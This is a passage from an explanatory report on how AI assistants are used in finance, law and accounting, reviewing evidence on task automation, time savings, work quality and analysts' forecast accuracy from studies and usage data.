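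On its July earnings call, JPMorgan said it was advising employees to think twice about how they use AI, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026). In September, Ducellier (2026) reported in the French trade publication LeMagIT that the bank had deployed about a thousand uses of AI, and that only 5% of them, or about 50, had a "significant" impact. A large number of uses is therefore weak evidence of a large effect, although those 50 could matter a great deal if they cover the bank's largest operations.

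JPMorgan's researchers also published a note in July about eight agents that sort market conditions into four types and shift money between investments accordingly. In simulations covering about two decades, all eight beat a conventional mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds after adjusting for risk, and the best added 0.7 percentage points a year. This was a research exercise and doesn't show that the bank has handed over asset allocation. The simulations may overstate the agents' performance, because language models learn from text written after the events being simulated and may have learned how they turned out.

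### A handover that Goldman Sachs reversed

Early in 2026, Goldman Sachs partnered with Anthropic to automate accounting for trades and other transactions, and vetting and onboarding new clients. These are back-office jobs with fixed procedures. Peter Torrente, who leads KPMG's US banking practice, told Reuters that investors were asking about the return on technology spending, and that banks would probably concentrate on areas where it was easier to see. High-volume processing is an obvious candidate, since a bank can count how many files it completes and what each one costs.

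Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, relays reports by Bloomberg and Techstrong that staff outside the bank's technology department, including traders and bankers, had been finding their own uses for Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools for months. Traders used them to monitor clients' order flow, produce text and charts, and build models of their positions. In July the bank's technology chief, Marco Argenti, praised employees who had built their own tools this way.

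Then in October Goldman changed its internal policy and limited the tools to engineers and "strats", the quantitative specialists who work between trading and technology. The affected teams had no in-house replacement, and their work slowed again. Cornelißen finds the bank's explanation weak and suspects the real problem was with rules and training. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) contrasts Goldman's policy with those of BNY, MUFG and Deutsche Bank.

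The traders' tasks had moved to software and then, at least in part, moved back. A survey of Goldman's traders in August would have found AI doing those tasks, and the same survey in November would not have, even though the models had not become any worse.

### How Anthropic sorts its users' conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. The January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), samples a million conversations from Anthropic's chat service and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Both samples come from one week in November 2025.

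A Claude model assigns each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists what people do in about 800 occupations. No person reads the conversations. A request to value a company would match a task that financial analysts perform, even if it came from a student or a retired investor, so the method doesn't identify the user's occupation.

The model also classifies each conversation by how the user and Claude worked together, using five patterns. Anthropic counts two of them as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user sets a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, as when someone asks for a summary of an annual report and accepts the result. In a "feedback loop", the user still delegates the task but sends back comments or corrections. The other three patterns, which count as augmentation, are revising a piece of work together over several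 turns, asking for an explanation, and asking Claude to check the user's work.

These labels don't always match what happens at work. If an analyst requests a draft in one message and then spends the afternoon rewriting it in Word, the index counts the task as automation because the rewriting happens outside the conversation. The labels also don't depend on how much judgment Claude exercises. Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide.

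In November 2025, 52% of chat conversations were classified as augmentation and 45% as automation. The automation share had been 41% in January 2025 and about 49% in August. Between August and November, Anthropic switched to a newer model to classify the conversations. This could explain part of the drop, although in Anthropic's experience such switches have had modest effects.

About three-quarters of the API records were automation. Much of the difference from chat follows from how businesses use the API. For example, an insurer's software might send each incoming invoice to Claude with the same instruction and store the answer in a database, with nobody there to discuss the invoice. Companies also tend to choose the API for tasks they can specify in advance, and office and administrative work made up a larger share of API traffic than of chat.

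But some of the difference may come from the data. Each API record is a single request and its answer, which Anthropic cannot link to earlier ones. If an analyst revises a forecast over ten turns in another company's product, the work appears in the index as ten separate exchanges, any of which could look like a simple instruction.

The figure has also been unstable. The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), found that automation had fallen sharply in the API data by February. The sample had changed, because Claude Code, which splits one programming job into many small requests, had grown to a large share of API traffic.

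Claude also doesn't complete every task it is handed. In the January data, Claude rated 67% of chat conversations and 49% of API records as successful. These ratings are a model's assessment of model output, and Anthropic checked them against human judgments on only a small set of examples. Even so, the usage data can include tasks that people tried and gave up on.

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic also classified what each conversation produced. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent application for office tasks, 20% produced documents or reports, 9% explanations, 7% draft emails, and 6% analyses or summaries. The choice of product strongly affected how much people delegated. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for the same kind of output had a single human instruction.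 An employer that moves its staff from a chat window to an agent may therefore automate more of the same tasks without deciding to.

### Financial and legal work in the records

To connect these tasks to whole occupations, Anthropic calculates a measure called observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). It begins with earlier ratings, from 2023, of whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task. A task that passes counts as covered if enough work-related use of it appears in Claude's data. Automated use then gets full weight and augmented use gets half. In simplified form,

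observed exposure = Σ (share of working time × weight)

where the weight is 1 for an automated task, 0.5 for an augmented one and 0 for one that is not covered.

In the earlier example, the analysts handed over four of the ten hours in each quarterly update and had help with the footnotes. If the footnotes take two hours, the exposure of this work is

0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

or 50%. Yet the team saved only three hours in ten. Exposure counts the work that AI touches, and the time it frees can be a good deal less.

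By this measure, financial and investment analysts have an exposure of 57%. CBS News lists them seventh among all occupations, behind computer programmers at 75% and data entry staff at 67%. A task can count as covered even if most analysts have never used Claude for it, so the 57% is not the share of work that AI does at a typical investment firm.

The wider occupational groups score lower. Yanatma (2026), in *How AI will reshape work*, sets observed exposure beside the share of tasks that a language model could in theory speed up:

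| Occupational group | Could speed up in theory | Observed exposure | Observed as a share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | 94.3% | 28.4% | 30% |
| Legal | 89.0% | 20.4% | 23% |
| Office and administrative | 90.0% | 34.3% | 38% |

Legal work has a large gap between possible and actual use, although it consists mostly of text. Anthropic suggests general reasons for such gaps, including legal constraints, the need for particular software, and the requirement that a person verify the result. All of these apply to law firms. AI cannot do some legal tasks at all, such as representing a client in court. The theoretical ratings date from early 2023, before any model could take in a whole contract file, so they may understate what current models could do.

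The later reports show that API workflows that monitor markets or positions, inform traders and propose specific investments at least doubled their share of traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. On chat, more people asked for help with management tasks such as preparing an investment memo. Tax questions reached eight times their usual level on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, though many surely came from people doing their own taxes.

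These data probably miss much of what large banks do with AI. The January chat sample covers free accounts and the Pro and Max subscriptions, which Anthropic describes as mostly consumer use. The API sample contains only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it misses banks' use of Claude through other cloud providers. Neither sample includes use of OpenAI's or Google's models. The index is therefore better at showing that people use AI for a certain task than at showing how much of an industry's work has moved to AI.

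In a survey linked to the June edition, about 9,700 Claude users estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and their estimates were higher than the observed exposure of their occupations. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year, most often because they thought AI lacked judgment and knowledge of the context. But the question was about what AI could do, not what respondents had handed over to it, and about 30% of them worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees.

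The table below orders tasks roughly by how far firms have handed them over.

| Task | How far it has gone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screening accounts, markets and research for matters that need attention | Agents do it daily, and advisers or bankers act on the results | Statements by UBS and JPMorgan |
| Placing trades and transfers | Agents do it once an adviser has approved | Statement by UBS |
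| Back-office processing | Agents do it, and a human manager checks their quality | Statement by BNY |
| Monitoring markets and proposing trades | Software sends these requests automatically, for unnamed users | API records |
| Drafting reports, emails and summaries | Common among individual users, with an unknown amount of rewriting | Chat and Cowork records |
| Reviewing earnings and updating company models | Agents on sale and some analysts using them, to an unknown extent | Vendor's account and usage records |
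| Vetting new clients and accounting for transactions | Goldman Sachs is automating them with Anthropic | Press reports |
| Pitchbooks, ledger reconciliation and month-end close | Agents on sale | Vendor's account |
| Traders' own charts and position models | Handed over informally, then restricted in October 2026 | Press reports on Goldman Sachs |
| Dealing with clients directly | Tests planned for summer 2026 | Statement by Morgan Stanley |
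| Portfolio decisions | Kept with people | Statement by Morgan Stanley |

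## How much time do they save, and what happens to the quality of the work?

People with an AI assistant typically finish a single well-defined task 12% to 70% sooner, and their work is usually as good or better. Over a whole working week, the time saving falls to a few per cent.

Two experiments from 2023 shaped later research. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT raised productivity on professional writing tasks and narrowed the gap between workers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied consultants and included a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. On that task, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution (*When the Scaffold Stays On*, 2026), a loss that a trial measuring only speed would miss.

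### Extracting information from bank reports

The experiment closest to routine work in finance comes mainly from the US Federal Reserve. *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction* (Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of a job that another team had done by hand. That team had read the public reports of 29 major banks, thousands of pages for each, to study what large banks were doing about climate change. It answered 150 questions per bank. Some answers were just a yes or no, while others were a bank's exact dollar exposure to an industry.

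Three professional analysts answered 30 of these questions for nine European banks. A computer randomly assigned about half the questions for each bank to the manual method, in which analysts had only the PDFs and a text search. For the other half, they typed one prompt into a retrieval tool and had to record its first answer without opening the documents. At least two weeks later, they returned to the questions they had answered with the tool, and could now ask it follow-up questions or consult the PDFs.

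The tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. For each prompt, it gave the model the 20 best-matching passages of 2,000 characters each, so the model received about 10,000 tokens from a collection of thousands of pages.

The analysts took an average of 4.0 minutes per question by hand and 1.2 minutes when they could use the tool freely, a saving of 70%. The paper's average of 0.3 minutes for the tool's first answer alone can't be right, because the shortest time in the data is half a minute. The three analysts' individual averages were between 0.5 and 0.7 minutes, which makes this method about seven times as fast as working by hand.

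Agreement with the earlier team's final answers rose from 52.9% by hand to 58.9% with the tool's first answer and 65.9% with free use of the tool, although Botti and colleagues had expected the tool to reduce accuracy somewhat. Only the improvement with free use was statistically significant, and part of it may come from practice, since the analysts were answering those questions for the second time. On the most complex questions, agreement was only 40.7% even with free use, compared with 34.5% by hand.

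The averages hide large differences between the analysts, whom the researchers had tested beforehand on banking and on AI tools:

| Analyst | Banking score | AI score | Agreement by hand | Agreement with free use of the tool | Minutes per question, by hand and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68.8% | 52.2% | 48.6% | 60.3% | 5.5 and 1.0 |
| B | 68.8% | 82.6% | 33.3% | 75.0% | 3.9 and 1.8 |
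| C | 87.5% | 21.7% | 72.9% | 66.7% | 1.9 and 1.2 |

Analyst B, who knew AI tools best, more than doubled their accuracy. Analyst C, who knew banking best, saved 42 seconds per question and became slightly less accurate. With only three analysts, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they suggest that an expert who already knows where to look may gain little.

The answers were also only first attempts. The researchers estimate that free use of the tool would save 203 of the 290 hours needed to answer all 150 questions for the 29 banks. But the earlier team spent much longer than 290 hours, because it reviewed its answers several times and discussed some as a group. If a bank needs answers of that quality, the assistant speeds up only the first stage.

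### Legal work

The trials in law are larger. Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds* describes an early one, in which 60 law students each completed four tasks, such as drafting a contract or a client memo, with or without GPT-4. The model cut the time by 12% to 32%, about equally for strong and weak students. The quality of the legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. On the tasks where GPT-4 was most useful, it helped weaker students more.

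*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools: OpenAI's o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that plans its response before giving it, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) explains that 127 law students each did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. The researchers randomly matched tools to tasks and graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

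Both tools saved time on five of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which covers the first version of the paper, puts the savings at 14% to 37% for Vincent and 12% to 28% for o1-preview. Quality rose on four tasks, by 8% to 15% with Vincent and 10% to 28% with o1-preview. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three tasks. Neither tool improved the quality of a confidentiality agreement, the only contract in the trial.

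The results for accuracy were mixed, except that o1-preview made students' work more accurate when they had to analyse a single document, a legal complaint. This is the task that most resembles reading a company filing. The students' work contained 11 hallucinations (material the model had invented) when they used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent, about as many as when they worked without AI.

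The published paper puts the gains in productivity at 50% to 130% on five tasks. These figures look much larger than the time savings, partly because of how percentages work. Someone who needs 37% less time per task can do

1 / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 1.59

times as many tasks, a gain of 59%. The rest presumably reflects the higher marks. Measured in time alone, the newer tools did about as well as GPT-4 had in the earlier trial. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but the main advance seems to have been in quality.

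A trial published in April 2026 used a more recent model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 law students a series of linked tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the design. The students had up to 75 minutes to combine five sources into a memo on the legal rule, and half of them used Gemini. Then, without AI, all the students took a short closed-book test and wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem. Finally, they all had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

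Students who used Gemini for the first memo finished sooner, and Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that their work improved by 50% to 70%. They also did better on the second memo, which everyone wrote without AI. The researchers suggest that the earlier help gave them a stronger foundation. But all the students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the Gemini group was working from better notes, which may account for some of the effect.

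In the last stage of the trial, everyone revised their drafts with Gemini. Weak drafts often improved, and strong ones sometimes got worse. Some of this could be chance, because a draft with an unusually high mark probably had some luck, and its mark would tend to fall on a second grading even if the revision changed nothing. The trial has no unaided revisions for comparison. Still, an experienced lawyer has reason to be careful about asking a model to quickly polish a good draft.

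### Accountants who chose to use AI

The law trials gave students set tasks, whereas Choi and Xie, accounting researchers at Stanford and MIT, studied accountants in their ordinary jobs. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, using data from a company that sells AI accounting software. The software sorts transactions into accounts, summarises contracts and flags anomalies.

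*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, quotes the main findings. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week than those who did not. Heavy users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours less in a 40-hour week, and more time communicating with clients and checking quality.

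CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) notes that the two groups did not differ significantly in how many different clients they had overall. The AI users may have worked on the same clients' books more often, which would be a smaller gain than serving 55% more clients.

AI users also finished each month's accounts 7.5 days sooner. The average was 21.6 days after the end of the month, so that would be a reduction of about 35%. But these are calendar days, which can include time spent waiting for invoices. Choi and Xie treated more detailed ledgers as a sign of quality, and found that AI users divided transactions among 12% more accounts, although a detailed ledger can still have transactions in the wrong accounts.

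The larger problem is that the firms chose to use AI. A well-run firm might both close its books quickly and be keen to try new software. In the registration for their study, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem and describe an experiment that addresses it by assigning AI help at random. In a pilot, participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without. This supports the direction of the findings but can't confirm the figures for clients or month-end.

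Experienced accountants gained the most. They used AI more than others did for simple categorisation and less for accruals, which record income and costs before money changes hands and require more judgment. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, they may also be better at interpreting the software's confidence scores for its suggestions. Choi and Xie told CFO Dive that less experienced staff may follow a suggestion even when its confidence score is low, or ignore one that would have helped.

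### A working week with Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Microsoft's researchers used software logs to compare workers who were randomly given access to Copilot with those who were not.

Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours. Workers replied to about as many conversations as before and at least as quickly, so they did not save the time by leaving emails unanswered.

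Many people with access rarely used the tool, so the researchers also estimated the saving for regular users. They couldn't simply compare regular users with everyone else, because people who take up a new tool may differ in other ways. Instead, they used a method that in essence divides the effect of having access by the share of workers whom access turned into regular users:

1.29 hours / 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

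The two published estimates imply a share of 0.36. The result is a 31% cut in email time, but the method assumes that occasional users saved nothing. If they saved a little, the 3.6-hour figure is too high.

Reports on the same experiment give several other figures for the time saved. The paper's summary gives two hours a week for workers who used Copilot in the second half of the trial, who made up 80% of those with access. An earlier version by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, also titled *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, gives three hours. The first report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covered about 6,000 workers at 56 firms and found a saving of half an hour a week, counting only time spent reading email.

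The first report found that workers with Copilot completed documents 12% faster. In the later analysis, access cut the average completion time by only about five hours out of 187, a difference that could be due to chance. Regular users, however, finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner. All these times include every hour between starting and completing a document, even nights and weekends.

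Workers used Copilot most often in connection with meetings, yet time in meetings did not fall. The researchers suggest that people can change how they handle their own email but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting or reassign a report. They tested this by checking whether workers changed more when more of their colleagues had Copilot, and found no significant difference. But even in the group with more users, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

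The logs also could not show what anyone wrote, so the experiment has no measure of quality.

### Three answers from the UK government

UK government departments tried Copilot from late 2024 and published three evaluations with different results. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 employees in 12 organisations and had no comparison group. In a survey near the end, 7,115 users chose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each range and got an average of 26 minutes a day.

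The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who had no licence, adjusting for job, grade and interest in AI. It estimated that users saved an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This appears to be an average per task, not a daily total, because the savings on searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes) are each larger. Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. The department had no measurements from before the trial, and staff got licences by volunteering or being nominated, so the adjustments may not remove all the differences between the groups.

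The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) was the most sceptical. About 300 of the department's 1,000 licence holders kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts then counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person did not use what Copilot had produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot.

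| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | Hours saved after both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Searching for information | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Preparing presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The second correction leaves out the value of new work. If a civil servant spends 15 minutes summarising a meeting that nobody would otherwise have summarised, the method counts 15 minutes lost, even if ten colleagues find the summary useful. The corrected figures are still a better guide to how much existing work the tool removed.

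The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, although staff had recorded large time savings on data analysis in their diaries. Overall, the department found no evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement.

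Both of these departments also took part in the cross-government experiment, so the three evaluations partly overlap. Much of the difference in their results probably comes from how they measured time.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between large and small estimates is arithmetic. The saving on a whole job is

share of working time spent on the task × share of that time saved

If an equity analyst spends one hour of a ten-hour quarterly update finding figures, an assistant that cuts that hour by 70% shortens the whole update by 7%. Estimates for whole jobs are about this size or smaller. Microsoft's 1.3 hours are about 3% of a 40-hour week, and the Government Digital Service's 26 minutes are about 6% of a working day. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found that generative AI reduced working time by 3.8% in a representative survey of South Korean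 workers.

Self-reports add another difficulty, because people have to guess how long the task would have taken without AI. How helpful a tool feels can also be misleading. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 workers write briefs with an AI assistant. The workers whose assistant first prompted them to set goals and break the task into parts wrote better briefs than the others, but rated the assistant as less helpful and more tiring to use.

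Software logs are also imperfect measures of time spent. Microsoft's researchers treated Outlook activity as one session until 15 minutes had passed without the user opening another email. Someone who opened emails at 9:00 and 9:10 could therefore register ten minutes of email time, whatever they did in between. Regular Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, which may account for some of the measured saving.

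Studies also differ in how much checking they include. When Botti and colleagues made analysts accept the first answer, the time included no checking. The students in the law trials could check as much as they wanted, but no client would suffer if they missed something. In Understanding AI's *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, a senior lawyer describes a junior colleague who used Copilot for an analysis that was vital to a case. Double-checking the results took longer than the time the colleague had saved.

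Other extra work is easy to overlook. In *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) followed eight master's students in internships and similar jobs for seven months. The students had to divide their work into pieces a chatbot could handle, write prompts, and evaluate and correct the answers. These small tasks were scattered through the day, so people might well leave them out when asked how long a report took.

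Finally, the trials tested old models, and none tested an agent. The Microsoft experiment took place during the first year that firms had Copilot, and the UK trials date from late 2024 and early 2025. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model named in any of these trials, had been replaced by the time Bednar and colleagues published their results. Midwest Frontier AI points out that academic publishing is too slow to keep up with new models.

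Current assistants could therefore save much more time than these trials found, especially on tasks that older models did badly. The size of the saving depends partly on how people use them. If an analyst still reads the filing and checks each number, a faster and more accurate model shortens only the rest of the job.

### Who gains most

The early studies suggested that AI helps weaker workers most. Noy and Zhang found this for writing, and the GPT-4 trial found it for the quality of some legal tasks. Choi and Xie found the opposite for accountants.

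One possible explanation is that skill with AI matters separately from skill at the job. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. Access to the model improved results on average. The ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and verify them predicted who would benefit, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were good at this gained a great deal, but some who were bad at it did worse with the model. Giving participants diagrams of the subject's main concepts made the results less unequal.

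This fits Botti and colleagues' results, in which the analyst with the best AI skills gained most and the one with the weakest lost accuracy. It could also reconcile the findings on experience. An assistant that writes a complete first draft can bring a weak writer close to the average while requiring little skill. But when software sorts transactions and reports a confidence level, the accountant must decide when to override it, which is easier with experience.

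### Where the saved time goes

The field studies can show whether jobs change, unlike the experiments on information extraction and legal work, in which the researchers chose the tasks. The field studies disagree, but in two of them workers moved away from routine tasks. The accountants Choi and Xie studied moved time from data entry to clients and quality checks, and users in the Department for Work and Pensions' survey also said they had shifted from routine work to project delivery and planning.

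In the Microsoft experiment, the only one of these field studies that assigned the tool at random, researchers could not detect any change in the amount or mix of regular Copilot users' tasks. These users gained nearly four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, but they did not complete more documents as main author, and their time in meetings did not change.

The studies may disagree because they covered different situations. The accountants' software took over a particular task, and many of them worked at firms that had decided to use it. The workers in the Microsoft study received a general assistant that most of their colleagues did not have, and in 2023 almost no firms planned to reorganise work around such tools. The logs were also coarse, so if a worker stopped summarising reports and started advising clients, both activities might appear only as time in Word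 or in meetings.

Workers may spend some of the saved time on things other than work. Suh and Oh found almost no correlation between how much time Korean workers saved and how much their output changed, and concluded that workers took most of the gain as leisure during working hours. The employer then gets the same work for the same wages. The assistant has displaced part of the task, but the employer can see no spare capacity, so it has no obvious reason to change how many people it employs.

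## Do financial analysts make better forecasts with them?

Researchers can measure the accuracy of an analyst's profit forecast by comparing it with the figure the company later reports, without relying on graders or users' memories. The evidence is mixed. Analysts at brokerages that invest more in AI tend to forecast more accurately, but a detailed study of one generative tool found slightly less accurate forecasts, mainly among analysts with heavy workloads.

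### Reports that cite FactSet

The data company FactSet announced an AI assistant called Mercury on 14 December 2023. Mercury answers typed questions from FactSet's databases, draws charts and helps assemble presentations. Xue, Zhang and Zhu used the launch as a natural experiment in *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025). They collected research reports that US brokerages published between January 2022 and October 2024 and matched them to the analysts' profit forecasts. They counted a report on several companies once for each company, which gave 46,853 report-company pairs.

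Analysts name their data sources under charts and tables, so the researchers could see which reports drew on FactSet. About a third did. The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another:

effect = (change in FactSet reports) − (change in other reports)

GPT-4o-mini listed the sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. FactSet reports had about 19 sources before the launch and 24 afterwards, while the number in other reports stayed roughly flat. The full estimates also adjust for differences between analysts, and for differences between companies and between brokerages in each year.

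After these adjustments, the number of information sources in the FactSet reports rose by 26%, topics by 24% and analytical methods by 21%, relative to the averages before the launch. Among reports of similar length, the increases were smaller, at roughly 12%, 9% and 10%. The researchers prefer the larger figures because AI may itself have made the reports longer.

FactSet reports also came out faster. The share published within three days of a company's results rose by 3.3 percentage points; the average for all reports was 29%. This gain in speed disappeared in two of the robustness checks, but the loss of accuracy remained. The first check reweighted the other reports to resemble the FactSet ones, and the second compared reports month by month.

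Xue and colleagues measure accuracy relative to other analysts:

accuracy = (peers' median error − analyst's own error) / spread of peers' errors

The peers are all analysts who forecast the same company's profit in the previous 90 days. Suppose their median error for the pump maker is 10 cents a share, with a standard deviation of 8 cents. An analyst who misses by 6 cents scores 0.5 for accuracy. After the launch, accuracy in FactSet reports fell by 0.157 compared with other reports, which would add about 1.3 cents to this analyst's error. For comparison, Xue and colleagues cite earlier research on analyst fatigue that found accuracy fell by 0.225 with each successive forecast an analyst made that day.

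The usually quoted figures come from the paper's first version, from November 2025, which reported 40% more sources, 34% broader topics, 25% more use of advanced methods and a 59% rise in forecast errors, or about $0.44 a share. The revision of September 2026 scores each forecast against other forecasts for the same company. This removes much of the effect of some companies being harder to predict than others, so the revision's figure of 0.157 is on a different scale from the 59%. The revision also describes its results more cautiously, as associations that plausibly reflect the effect of AI.

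### Workload and attention

The researchers suspected that the assistant gave analysts more evidence than they had time to check and combine. They therefore split the sample by three signs of a heavy workload:

| Sign of a heavy workload | Change in accuracy, heavier load | Change in accuracy, lighter load |
|---|---|---|
| Covers more companies than the median analyst | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Works in a smaller team | −0.191 | −0.020 |
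| Revises forecasts for two or more companies that day | −0.205 | −0.066 |

None of the changes in the lighter-load column is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the differences between the columns are also uncertain. Only the first difference is significant at the usual 5% level, and only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient because it tests only for a difference in the expected direction.

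The assistant may also have supplied more conflicting evidence. After the launch, FactSet reports contained a wider mix of good and bad signs about future profit, and reports with a wider mix had less accurate forecasts. However, this accounts for very little of the decline. Multiplying the two estimates gives

0.016 × 0.256 ≈ 0.004

or less than 3% of the 0.157. If limited attention is the cause, most of the harm must come from something else, such as the sheer amount of material to check.

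Xue and colleagues also tested whether the information itself had become worse. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict each company's earnings. Its 66 inputs included the signals from the analyst's report, the company's past figures and other analysts' recent forecasts. In each of 100 rounds, they trained it on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. The analysts' accuracy fell by an average of 0.100, while the model's showed no statistically significant change (+0.018). A model doesn't get tired or run out of time, so the researchers take the contrast as evidence that the problem lay in human attention.

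The test might not detect poor information in the reports, though, if the random forest relied mostly on other analysts' forecasts and the company's history, which are the same whichever report it receives. The model also trained on data from the whole period, so it could learn from events that the analysts could not have foreseen.

Other tests make bad information a less likely explanation. The signals in FactSet reports predicted later changes in earnings about as well as those in other reports. The text was no more repetitive and no harder to read. The loss of accuracy was also no larger in reports that came out quickly, although it would have been if analysts had skipped their checks to save time.

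### Did the analysts use the assistant?

The study's main weakness is that it measures citations of FactSet, not use of Mercury. It therefore counts an analyst who downloads a table of share prices and cites FactSet as exposed to AI, but not one who pastes a filing into ChatGPT and cites Bloomberg.

Many of the citing analysts may never have used Mercury. FactSet described it as a beta release to support the work of junior bankers, who don't usually publish profit forecasts. By the end of FactSet's 2024 financial year, its preview programme for AI products had a little over 50 client firms, including wealth managers and investors. The researchers found only weak evidence of AI use in the reports' writing. After the launch, an AI detector flagged more FactSet reports and sentences became more uniform, but both results narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold. A third measure, how predictable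 the wording was, showed no clear change.

Analysts' own accounts also suggest limited use. In *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry*, published almost a year after the FactSet data end, Christ, Kim and Yip (2025) surveyed 190 analysts at 140 firms that publish research for investors. Of these analysts, 58% said they used AI at least "a little", but the average answer was only 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal), and respondents planned to increase their use only slightly. A newer survey of 529 finance professionals by Hebbia, which sells AI to financial firms, found that 93% used AI or were evaluating it, but only 25% said their firm or team had fully integrated it (Knowles, 2026, *Survey finds AI core to Wall Street research workflows*). The two surveys are hard to compare because Hebbia's also covered dealmakers and investors, and its 93% includes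 people who may not yet use AI.

Xue and colleagues argue that counting non-users as users makes their estimate too small. This is normally true, but it also means that the effect on actual users would have to be large. Suppose analysts used the assistant for one in five of the later FactSet reports, and the other four did not change. The loss of accuracy in the reports that used it would then be

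0.157 / 0.2 ≈ 0.79

which is more than three times the fatigue effect. A beta product would be unlikely to do that much damage. Either many more analysts used it, or something else about the FactSet reports changed.

The mix of reports changed during the study. FactSet's share of citing reports rose from around 25% in the third quarter of 2023 to about 50% at the end, while citations of its competitor Refinitiv fell quickly. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo together supplied about 60% of the sample, so a change in habits at either bank could have influenced the result. Adjusting for analyst and brokerage removes some of this problem, but an analyst may still choose FactSet for the companies or quarters that need more research.

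The comparison group also had AI tools. Institutional Investor's *On The Heels of Bloomberg, FactSet Launches Its Own AI Earnings Tool* describes a second FactSet assistant, which searches and summarises earnings calls and already had more than 4,000 users. FactSet released it weeks after Bloomberg released a similar tool. Xue and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in reports that cited Bloomberg or other competitors. That makes an industry-wide change a less likely explanation, but it also means that forecasts do not always get worse when an AI tool is added.

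### Studies that find gains

Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang, in *AI-powered Analysts*, compared brokerages instead of individual reports. Analysts at firms with greater AI integration made more accurate forecasts, and their revisions gave investors more information. Analysts who had covered a company for less time benefited most. AI also reduced the harm from decision fatigue and over-optimism.

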